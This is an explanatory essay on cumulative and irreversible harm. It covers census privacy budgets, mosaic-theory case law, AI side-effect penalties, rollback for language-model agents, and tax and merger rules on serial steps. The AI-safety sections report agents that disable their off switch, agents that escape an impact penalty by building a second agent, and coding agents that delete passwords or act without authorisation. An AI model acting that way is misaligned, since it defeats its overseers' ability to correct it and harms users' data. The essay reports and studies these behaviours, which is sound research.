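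The budget covers only the releases that the publisher counts. If a hospital and an insurer each release data about the same patient with an epsilon of 1, the patient's total is 2, and it's possible that neither organisation knows. The budget also can't undo earlier releases. The bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, but anyone can still download the 2010 tables, and most people's race and birth date have not changed since.

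A privacy budget can also be too large to guarantee much. The bureau allowed a total epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 tables used to draw voting districts, far above the 10 in the example. A test gives better evidence that the bureau's system protects people. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, the attack was right about people who stood out only 22% of the time, about as often as guessing in proportion. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time under a stronger version of the bureau's older method, which swapped half of all households with households elsewhere.

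On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise from everything the U.S. Census Bureau publishes, so the bureau can no longer use differential privacy in new products. The policy makes *coarsening*, such as rounding or wider age groups, the preferred method and allows the bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. Noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, according to the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), and those concerns are reasonable for small census blocks.

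However, coarse tables can also reveal more when combined. In 2010 one table gave age groups for everybody in a block and another gave single years of age for the young, so together they produced a finer breakdown than either contained. Coarsening has no general method, like adding epsilons, for tracking the combined privacy loss, so the bureau will have to test its tables together or publish fewer of them. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts expect useful figures on small areas and groups to suffer. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, argues that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality. The bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

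### State secrets and tracked phones

American courts have accepted mosaic arguments both from governments trying to keep secrets and from people under government surveillance. In CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of researchers who worked on MKULTRA, its Cold War programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court reasoned that a detail that seems trivial to an outsider "may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view, such as a foreign intelligence service.

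Just Security reports that since the attacks of September 2001, the US government has more often resisted Freedom of Information Act requests by arguing that seemingly harmless information could become revealing when combined. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) argues that nobody disputes that small facts can become significant in combination, but that this doesn't show that a particular document is dangerous.

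In a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, the legal scholar David Pozen argued that the mosaic theory is basically valid but that agencies use it to make claims nobody can disprove. An official can tell a judge that a dull document would complete a picture for an enemy. The official can't describe the picture without giving it away, and the judge doesn't know which pieces the enemy already has. A government could use this argument to withhold almost any document, so Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely. A manager who assumes the worst about every step has a similar problem and can't approve any. A statistical agency can at least calculate epsilon, a bound on privacy loss, but nobody can calculate an equivalent for intelligence files.

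In 2010 a federal appeals court used the idea against the government. According to emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, the court quoted the line from Sims in United States v. Maynard, the first big decision to apply a mosaic theory to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Hardly anyone could have seen all of the car's journeys, even though each one was in public view. The Supreme Court heard the case in 2012 as United States v. Jones and ruled that attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices also agreed that tracking of this length invades privacy. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court extended this to seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone had used.

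Location records are very distinctive. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and others in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

If the harm comes from accumulating data, a court may conclude that a short record is harmless. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained two hours of phone location data from Google, and an appeals panel held in 2024 that this was not a search. The panel called the data an "individual trip viewed in isolation" that revealed little about the suspect's life, in a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

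In June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that obtaining phone location data is a search even if the data covers only a short time, because a few hours can reveal a person's political, religious or sexual associations. The police in the case needed little data to narrow their search. Google first gave them records without names for 19 phones near the robbed bank. They compared these with what they knew of the robbery, asked for further movements of nine phones, and then asked for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

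A rule that protected only long records would also have let the police collect a week of movements in two-hour pieces, each too short to be protected. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was valid.

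## Measuring side effects from a fixed or a moving starting point

A statistical agency can add up the privacy loss from its tables because each table's loss is expressed as a number. AI-safety researchers have looked for a similar number for side effects, which are changes a system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. One proposal, from 2018, was to measure how many other situations an action makes unreachable.

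Measures of side effects came from reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will knock over a vase in its way. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything the robot might break. If they instead penalize making situations unreachable, they cover the vase without having to list it, because the robot can't make a broken vase whole again.

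### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019, give the agent this score at each step:

task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the present situation falls short of a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, since the detour takes only a little longer, but a cooking robot still breaks eggs, because it has to break them to make an omelette.

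The simplest choice for d is whether the agent can return to the baseline. This gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In one test, a box blocks the agent's path. If the agent pushes the box sideways, it can push the box back later but ends up on the other side, so it can't restore the starting situation exactly. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box is stuck for good. Both options get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

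*Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging the loss over all situations:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

The sum runs over every possible situation s, and |S| is the number of them. The present situation is x and the baseline is b. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. If the agent could reach all 100 situations from the baseline and can now reach 98, d is 0.02. Another version lowers R by about 1% for each step, so a long detour also counts as a small loss.

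### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* penalises an action a by

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. Qᵢ(nothing) is the total if it did nothing at this step instead. The goals don't need to be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five could be enough, because an action such as breaking a machine interferes with many goals at once.

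Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, an agent that disables the switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than one that does nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. In a test, the agent disabled the switch under relative reachability and under a losses-only version of the new penalty, but not under the full version.

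Penalising gains has drawbacks too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine a chemical plant whose AI system finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The system should use it, but a penalty on impact would discourage it from doing so. An agent may also be able to avoid the penalty on gains by building a second agent, whose abilities don't count as its own. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say this doesn't work against a penalty on losses.

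Both penalties measure what the agent can still do. If the agent ruined a smallholder's land, the damage would count only as far as it limited the agent. Pols and Romijn would call this reversibility for the agent, which may be quite different from reversibility for the people affected.

### Three baselines

The baseline can be the situation at the start, the situation that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the situation that would exist if it had not acted at the latest step. Only the last depends on the agent's earlier actions.

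Krakovna and colleagues compared them in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a spot nearby. In another, the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The table shows the results for relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Situation at the start | Agent takes it off the belt | Agent rescues it |
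| If the agent had never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it, then in most versions puts it back |
| If the agent had not acted at the latest step | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it |

When side effects are measured from a fixed starting point, the agent is penalized for changes that other people cause. For example, if a customer eats a dish of sushi, nobody can restore it, so the agent stops the customer from eating to avoid the penalty.

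If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline. An intact vase therefore counts as a departure from it, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent can end the penalty by letting the vase break.

The moving baseline did best, but these results are a best case because, for each test, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Designers who had such a measure for a real system could use it as the reward.

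### Ten small losses

A baseline that moves at every step does not necessarily have the same weakness as a step check, even though neither measures change from the start. Suppose an agent has 100 options, and each of ten actions removes two of them. All ten actions pass a step check with a limit of 5%, although together they remove 20 options.

| Action | Options left | Loss from the latest step | Loss since the start |
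|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| Sum over all ten steps | – | 20 | 110 |

If the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each lost option, the total penalty under the moving baseline is 20. An agent that plans ahead would not start a task with a reward of 15 on completion. The moving baseline alone therefore still counts the accumulated loss. The step check misses it because it treats any loss below 5% as zero.

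The fixed baseline gives 110 because the agent is penalized again at each step for options it lost earlier. A designer could correct for this by applying the penalty only once, at the end.

A penalty still doesn't limit how many options an agent can eliminate. If each action brought a reward of 3 units and a penalty of 2, an agent with enough such actions available would carry on until no options were left. The penalty for eliminating the last two options would be no larger than for the first two, even if the last two mattered far more.

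### Effects that arrive later

The moving baseline fails when an action has delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks three steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole and can still be taken off, so the agent has lost few options. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the penalty is zero.

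Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the only goal in the penalty is to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second step. At their usual settings, the penalty would be 250 if it were measured against actually being shut down.

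The usual fix is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards in either case. The vase breaks only in the future with the action, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. This method can overstate the harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps would be penalized for a bad landing, because in the simulation it does nothing to prepare for landing.

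Even with this repair, the agent has no incentive to prevent effects it has already set in motion. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Under attainable utility preservation, closing the door may even add to the penalty, because saving the vase also changes what the agent can do.

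The same would happen with the benefits office's copied records. On day 0, the office would be penalized for having copies it could never delete after day 30. From then on, the copies would be part of the baseline, so the office would get no reward for deleting them by day 30.

Victoria Krakovna has given a more alarming example. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, and will then coast through a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The car is penalized for the collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the car no reason to brake.

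Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a program driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The program would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### What a fixed baseline costs

Both fixed baselines give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase is whole in the situation it has to match. But they also give it a reason to interfere with the sushi or put the rescued vase back. Undoing old changes can do more harm than undoing recent ones. Naiff and Goel warn that other people may have made decisions that rely on the old changes.

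It is also hard to work out what would have happened if a system had never acted. If a company switched on an AI system and it did nothing, engineers would probably replace it with another. Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects, for instance on the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent whose actions had such effects would receive a large penalty for almost anything it did, and might do nothing at all. The moving baseline has the same problem.

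Some of these problems arise only because the agent is trying to lower its penalty. A manager who reads a weekly figure for the distance from day 0 has no reason to put a vase back on a belt, so a fixed baseline is less risky in a report to a person than in an agent's reward.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI-safety researcher, described a problem that affects all three baselines. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a blue button and is penalized for changes in its ability to reach a red one. That ability starts at 5. On the direct route the robot passes close to the red button, so the ability rises to 9 and then falls back to 5. With the moving baseline, the robot loses 4 points for the rise and 4 for the fall, which leaves it with 2.

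Now suppose the robot can first lock its steering so that it can't turn towards the red button. Its ability falls from 5 to 0, which incurs a penalty of 5, but it then walks past with no further penalty and is left with 5. With a fixed baseline, it would restrict itself just enough to hold the ability at 5 along the way. In both cases, a penalty meant to preserve options leads the robot to give some up, even though it was never going to press the red button.

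Armstrong calls this inconsistency over time, because the robot would sacrifice something to limit its own later choices. One reply is that the inconsistency disappears if the description of each situation includes the state of the lock. But the penalty would still depend on whether the lock was on, which nobody intended. Another reply is that its designers may sometimes want a robot that limits its own power.

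### Krakovna's trade-off

Krakovna later described the choice of baseline as a trade-off. If the baseline moves at every step, the agent has no reason to undo its task, but it also has no reason to undo harm it has set in motion. The agent should keep an effect that is part of the task, like the rescued vase, and undo one that was only a means to it, like the open door.

Krakovna's solution is to compare the current situation with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted, and to use the task reward to protect the result. If the agent earned a reward at every step while the vase was whole, it would no longer benefit from putting the vase back on the belt.

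Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to make the agent protect the result might also make it ignore the side effects of doing so. Some tasks, such as running a factory, never finish. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last objection is serious because one purpose of these penalties was to keep agents easy to correct.

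In the online discussion of Krakovna's proposal, one reader asked whether the baseline should describe what ought to happen, so that an agent would be penalized for leaving a bad outcome alone. Krakovna replied that the baseline only separates the agent's effects from everything else, and that people would have to specify what ought to happen for each setting.

Krakovna also suggested a compromise that restarts the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Naiff and Goel describe another, in which the agent chooses a plan for several steps and compares it with doing nothing for that whole period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door before leaving, but not to reverse a change from last year. Harm that appeared after the period would still not be counted, so the length of the period matters.

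### Tests on language-model agents

Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of situations, which is possible only in very small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes such measures as limited to simple settings, because they require the agent's surroundings to be fully observable. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extended attainable utility preservation to partly hidden surroundings, but with proofs instead of experiments on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a related penalty on language-model agents. This penalty was based on ratings from other models instead of lost options, and it reduced ethical violations in a text-based game.

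Most recent tests of side effects measure whether the user authorised an action, not what the action made unreachable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, such as forwarding an email when two messages fitted the description. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, the agent also changed or sent something without permission. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder, and three deleted the only copy of some live passwords. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks built to expose such harm, coding agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average but only 37.0% safely.

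These tests can't replace a measure of lost options. An agent can delete an unauthorised comment a minute after posting it, while a deletion the user requested may be permanent.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested more directly whether models notice that an action will remove a later option. In 60 invented worlds, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. It could not change anything it had read about, so reading the wrong record ruined the plan. DeepSeek Flash rarely read the wrong record, but four other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read it in a quarter to three quarters of their attempts.

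For three of those four models, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The repeated reminder worked as well as notes naming exactly what each record would lock. These three models could evidently identify which option they were about to lose, but did so reliably only when prompted at each record.

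## Computing whether a whole plan can be undone

Reminding a language model at every record is a laborious way to find out which options a plan will remove. A planning program can work this out before anyone acts, if someone has described the possible situations and actions to it.

### States, actions and reverse plans

STRIPS, a classic planning language, describes a state as a list of true facts. It describes an action with three lists: the facts it requires, adds and removes. To predict the next state, a program deletes the removed facts from the current list and inserts the added ones. In the benefits office's plan, connecting the tax office would require "new system running" and add "tax office connected".

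If the state before an action is known, a program can use ordinary search to look for a reverse plan. But Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that this state is generally unknown.

Faber and colleagues describe a world with one fact, which could be that a lamp is on, and two actions. Switching the lamp off requires it to be on, so switching it on again always undoes this. Switching the lamp on is allowed whether it is on or off. If it was off before, switching it off undoes the action, but if it was already on, the way to undo the action is to do nothing. The lamp ends up on in both cases, so no single procedure works for both, although someone who had noted the earlier state could choose the right one. An action can therefore be reversible from each state separately without being uniformly reversible, which requires one procedure for every state.

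Many such actions change a fact that their requirements don't mention, which a program can detect without searching. No single procedure is guaranteed to undo these actions from every state. Copying the office's records is one of them, unless the step requires the new system to be empty.

Eiter and colleagues allow a reverse plan for a whole series of actions to include a condition. Suppose an agent's last action was to throw a block towards position 4. Carrying the block from position 4 back to its first position undoes the series only if the throw landed there, so the program stores that condition with the plan. Finding reverse plans is generally slow, so they build their library of plans in advance. Assembling a reversal from the library is then fast, and in some cases the time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

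### What it costs to undo an order

An action can have several possible outcomes, and so can the actions that would undo it. An action is *weakly reversible* if, after each outcome, some series of actions could restore the original state. It is *strongly reversible* if some procedure is certain to restore that state eventually. In 2026, Canonaco and colleagues added costs to these definitions.

Their example is an agent that shops online. Returning a delivered item costs 10 and every other action costs 1.

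| What the agent did | What happened | Cheapest way back | Cost | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added an item to the cart | It is in the cart | Remove it | 1 | 1 |
| Added an item to the cart | It had sold out | Search for another | 1 | 1 |
| Placed the order | It has not shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 3 | None |
| Placed the order | It has shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 12 | None |

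Undoing an order has no cost limit because the last action, adding the item to the cart again, can fail any number of times. After each failure, the agent has to search and try again. The order is still strongly reversible, assuming that an action repeated often enough will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes.

Even when the worst-case cost has no limit, high costs may be rare. If each attempt succeeded half the time, the cost of undoing a shipped order would average 14 and exceed 20 only about 3% of the time. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages because their models contain no probabilities.

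The example also shows that exact restoration can require more than the buyer wants. A buyer who regrets the order probably wants the money back without needing the item back in the cart, and could stop after returning the item, at a cost of 10.

### Certificates for 1,871 actions

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 small artificial worlds that planning researchers use as benchmarks.

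| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Reversal guaranteed, with a finite worst-case cost | 383 |
| Reversal guaranteed eventually, but with no limit on the cost | 506 |
| Reversal possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Proved irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

The program certified that the 900 actions in the top three rows can be reversed. If each action counts as one step, none of the 383 with a finite worst case takes more than two steps to undo, so the method mostly confirmed easy cases. Of the 506 with no limit, 504 come from a single world, so their large share is weak evidence about actions in general. The program also considered only actions that involve the facts in the original action's requirements. A wider search might find a shorter reversal, or one with a limit.

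Canonaco and colleagues also prove theorems about merging procedures that undo the same action from different states. Suppose one procedure undoes an order from a local shop at a cost of at most 3, and another undoes an order from a foreign shop at a cost of at most 12. If the two don't interfere with each other, the merged procedure undoes either order at a cost of at most 12. The theorems don't add up the costs of undoing a sequence of actions. A buyer who had placed both orders might have to pay 15 to undo them, and a budget for undoing the whole plan has to cover that total.

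### Searching from the end of the plan to its start

To set a budget for a whole plan, one can give a planning program the predicted final state as its starting point and the original state as its goal. The plan's reversal cost is then

C = min Σ c(a)

c(a) is the cost of action a, the sum is over the actions in one return plan, and the minimum is over all possible return plans. The plan passes if C is within the budget. Since both states are known, this is an ordinary planning problem.

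The benefits office would need 24 staff-days to undo its six steps one at a time. Suppose that, once new cases no longer go to the new system, the supplier can remove that system using 6 staff-days of the office's time. This would delete the copies, end the parallel running and disconnect the tax office all at once. The office would renew the licence, move the staff back, send new cases to the old system again and then have the supplier remove the new one, for a total of 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 18 staff-days. With a budget of 20 staff-days, the plan would fail a check that adds up the separate reversals but pass one that uses the search.

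This ignores the deadline for deleting the copies. The office can include the deadline by adding the date to the state, and the search from day 35 will then find no way back. But the goal can't include the date, because nobody can return to day 0. The goal should probably also leave out new cases filed in the meantime. By leaving out a fact, the office agrees to accept a difference in it, so writing the goal means deciding how much compensation to accept in place of restoration.

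If the plan could end in several states, the program has to search from each of them and use the highest cost. It also has to search from the states along the way, since the office might stop after the third step.

### How hard the search can be

Thirty true-or-false facts allow more than a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether a single action is weakly reversible is PSPACE-complete, as ordinary planning is. Every known method for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that deciding whether an action is strongly reversible is EXPTIME-complete, which means that no method can avoid exponential time in the worst case.

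Med and colleagues left open exactly how hard it is to find a single guaranteed procedure for all states. Much as in the lamp example, the difficulty is that return routes to two different starting states may pass through the same state, and a procedure that uses only the current state can't determine which route to continue.

Restricting the search to short reverse plans makes the problem easier. According to Faber and colleagues, finding a single plan that works for every state is then NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed plan quickly even if finding one takes a long time.

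Small problems can often be solved quickly. On a laptop, the program of Canonaco and colleagues took an average of 0.05 seconds to look for a weak reversal and 4.2 seconds for a strong one. They also tested a quick check that estimates the reversal cost without ever overestimating it. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the program can reject the action without a full search. The check rejected 788 of 1,178 actions with a budget of 1, but only 64 with a budget of 10. A whole plan would usually take more steps to undo than a single action, so the search could take much longer.

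### How AI agents undo their work

Many systems for AI agents borrow from the *saga* to undo a plan, and most do not search for the easiest way back. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for databases in 1987. It divides a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action. If a travel system has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

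*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. The system records which operations depend on which, and after a failure it uses these links to choose the compensating actions and their order. It also keeps the information each compensating action will need. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version alongside their own gate, POLAR, on the same airline, shop and telecoms tasks. The simplified version raised the average task score in seven of the eighteen combinations of model and company, compared with eight for POLAR. They warn that their version is an adaptation, so this is only indirect evidence about *SagaLLM*.

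A person can inspect POLAR's undo sequence before a change goes ahead, but a score based on the weakest step doesn't reflect losses that add up across steps. Suppose cancelling a booking costs a fee and scores 0.81. One cancellation passes the 0.80 threshold, and so does a series of ten, although the ten cost ten fees in total.

The search for undo sequences may also have contributed little to POLAR's results. In another test with one small model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed the information the gate needed to find any undo sequence, so it refused nearly every change. The average task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the complete gate, so refusing changes could alone explain the whole gain. POLAR never ran the sequences it produced, so the test did not show whether they would have worked.

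*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. The agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports using simulated tools. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

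| What the agent did after the change | Quality | Finished steps discarded | Thousands of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict preserved far more work than starting again and gave results of similar quality, but it did not reduce the amount of computing. The published algorithm undoes actions from oldest to newest, the opposite of a saga. Undoing the oldest first could fail if a later action depended on an earlier one, but this hardly mattered in the tests, where the agent undid fewer than one action per run on average.

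With checkpoints, an agent doesn't need a separate undo action for each step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's working files and the text it is working from each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and restart from there with a note about what went wrong. In one run, an agent used the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. It went back to just before the mistake and kept its earlier repairs.

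Rewinding both the text and the files raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering assignments from 62.2% to 87.8%. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the text but not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. An agent whose memory is rewound without its files may be wrong about what the files contain. Rewinding rescued only 30% of 50 runs that had already failed, though continuing without rewinding rescued just 8%.

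| System | When it prepares the way back | What it can't restore or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *SagaLLM* | Before and after a failure | Anything that has no compensating action |
| POLAR | Before each change | Effects outside the company's records, which it blocks |
| *Revisable by Design* | When the user changes the request | Time and computing already spent |
| AgentRewind | At every decision by the model | Network requests, outside services and their state |

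An agent's effects on outside services often matter most to other people. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, include commitments such as a half-finished purchase in what an agent must track. They classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and describe rollback as the rarest capability. Their collection is incomplete, but it suggests that researchers have put more effort into helping agents remember than recover.

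### What the model leaves out

A search for a way to undo a plan can give the wrong answer if its description of the world is incomplete. In one of Eiter and colleagues' examples, an agent can put a puppy in water or dry it with a towel, but can dry it only when it is out of the water. The description includes no action for taking the puppy out, so a program would conclude that putting it in is irreversible. That conclusion follows from the description, but it is too strict if the agent could actually take the puppy out. Omitting an effect can instead make the program too lenient. For example, if a description of Git left out the markers that exist only during a merge, the program could certify an undo that failed to restore them.

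Other people's reactions are harder to describe. A modeller can treat them as possible outcomes and require a way back from each combination, but five possible reactions to each of six steps give 15,625 combinations, and any reaction that nobody thought of will still be missing from the model. The theory of strong reversal also assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, which is plausible for a shop that restocks its shelves but not for a tax office that will keep refusing to disconnect.

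An agent built on a language model may also have no complete plan to check, because it usually chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. Even if it has a complete plan, a user can change the request halfway through, and the predicted final state is then wrong.

### Checking the way back at every step

Even without a complete plan, an agent can check before each step what it would take to return to the original start, as the benefits office's manager could have done each week. If the agent took 200 steps and each search took as long as Canonaco and colleagues' searches did on average, the searches would take about 9 seconds in total for weak reversal and 14 minutes for strong reversal. They could take far longer in a larger world.

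Most of these searches are unnecessary. Suppose returning to the start now costs D, and undoing the next step would cost r. Then

new cost of returning ≤ D + r

because the agent could undo the new step and then follow the old route. As long as D + r is within the budget, the step can go ahead without a search. With a budget of 20 staff-days, the benefits office could take its first five steps without a search. The sixth would bring the total to 24, so the office would run a search, find the 18-day route through the supplier and carry on from a total of 18.

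The addition is valid only while the old route still works, and the route can close between steps, when a deadline passes or another department builds on the new system. The office therefore also has to check at regular intervals that the route is open and will still be open at the next check. If asking the other departments takes half a staff-day, six weekly checks take 3 staff-days, which is little effort compared with dealing with a failed return. But an agent that acts every few seconds can't stop to ask people each time.

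Checks could instead become more frequent as the risk grows. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews an agent's progress and schedules the next review sooner if the situation looks urgent. Combined with a method for choosing checkpoints and keeping lessons from failed attempts, this raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The model assesses only whether the agent's current approach is still promising, but the same kind of schedule could also be used to check whether the agent's actions can still be undone.

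Checkpoints would make the repeated check simpler. If an agent copies its files before it starts, it can restore them in one operation after any number of edits. The check then needs to cover only effects outside those files, such as messages, payments and other people's reliance on the agent's work.

A check against the original start also becomes harder to pass as the project advances, because every useful change adds to the work of going back. An office that wants the new system will eventually have to accept a completed stage as its new start. If it does this after every step, the check becomes an ordinary step check. If it does this after every five steps and allows up to 20 staff-days for undoing each five, undoing twenty steps could still take 80 staff-days even though every check passed.

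## Rules that judge a series of steps as a whole

A limit on each step gives people a reason to take more, smaller steps that each stay within it. Some legal rules therefore treat a whole series as one act. Whoever writes such a rule must decide which steps belong together, how far back to count, and what should happen when the total is too large.

### Three tests in American tax law

The tax on a business deal can depend on the steps the parties take to complete it. Under the *step-transaction doctrine*, American courts can disregard the intermediate steps and tax the parties as if they had achieved the result directly. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax.

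A federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a grocery business in 1991. Super Market Developers owned nearly all of a company called Weston. A parent can deduct a loss if it sells such a subsidiary's assets to an outsider, but not if it liquidates the subsidiary and takes over the assets itself. Super Market Developers merged Weston into another company, which immediately sold most of Weston's assets back. Super Market Developers called this a sale and reported a loss of $2,353,258, according to the decision in Tax Notes. The court disallowed the loss because the parent had ended up with most of Weston's assets, much as it would have after a liquidation.

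Courts have used three tests to decide whether steps belong together. Under the binding-commitment test, they combine the steps only if whoever took the first was already obliged to take the rest. In Commissioner v. Gordon (1968), a telephone company offered its shareholders 57% of a new company's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted both stages to count as one tax-free distribution. The Supreme Court refused because nothing in 1961 had committed the company to the second stage. People can easily avoid this test by not signing anything, and California Tax Lawyer (2002) reports that most courts have found it far too rigid.

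The end-result test is met if the parties meant from the start to reach the final result by these steps. Under the mutual-interdependence test, the court considers whether the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones, which it can often judge from the deal itself.

The interdependence test can also work in a taxpayer's favor. In the US Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners sold three parcels at a discount to the Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, and deducted the discounts as gifts. The IRS wanted to combine the sales and disallow the deductions. The court refused, because the charity had a separate option on each parcel and could have bought one without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

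The doctrine has no fixed time limit, but Wood LLP, a tax law firm, notes that courts consider how much time passed between the steps. In 1982 an appeals court treated a merger between McDonald's and some of its franchisees and the franchisees' sale of their new shares six months later as a single transaction, although the franchisees had never been required to sell.

### Companies that buy their rivals one at a time

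American merger agencies measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 and either leaves the market highly concentrated or gives the merged company over 30% of it.

Suppose a chain of clinics with 20% of a market buys rivals with 1% each. When the chain's share is s, the next purchase raises the index by

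(s + 1)² − s² − 1 = 2s

The first purchase raises the index by 40 and the thirty-first by 100, so no single purchase exceeds the limit. After the thirty-first, the chain has 51% of the market, and its purchases have raised the index by a total of 2,170.

Under *Guideline 8* of their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may judge a series of acquisitions as a whole. The acquisitions must be in the same or related lines of business and form an anticompetitive "pattern or strategy". The guideline sets no time limit and no separate threshold for the total. The agencies can use the buyer's earlier deals and internal plans as evidence.

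The 2023 guidelines still applied in 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept them after the change of president because guidelines that changed with every administration would be "largely worthless to businesses and the courts", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Navigating the Evolving Global Antitrust Landscape*. But judges don't have to follow them, and agencies might not use every power they describe. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) calls their effect on high-tech mergers "a null result", although they gave the agencies a way to challenge serial acquisitions.

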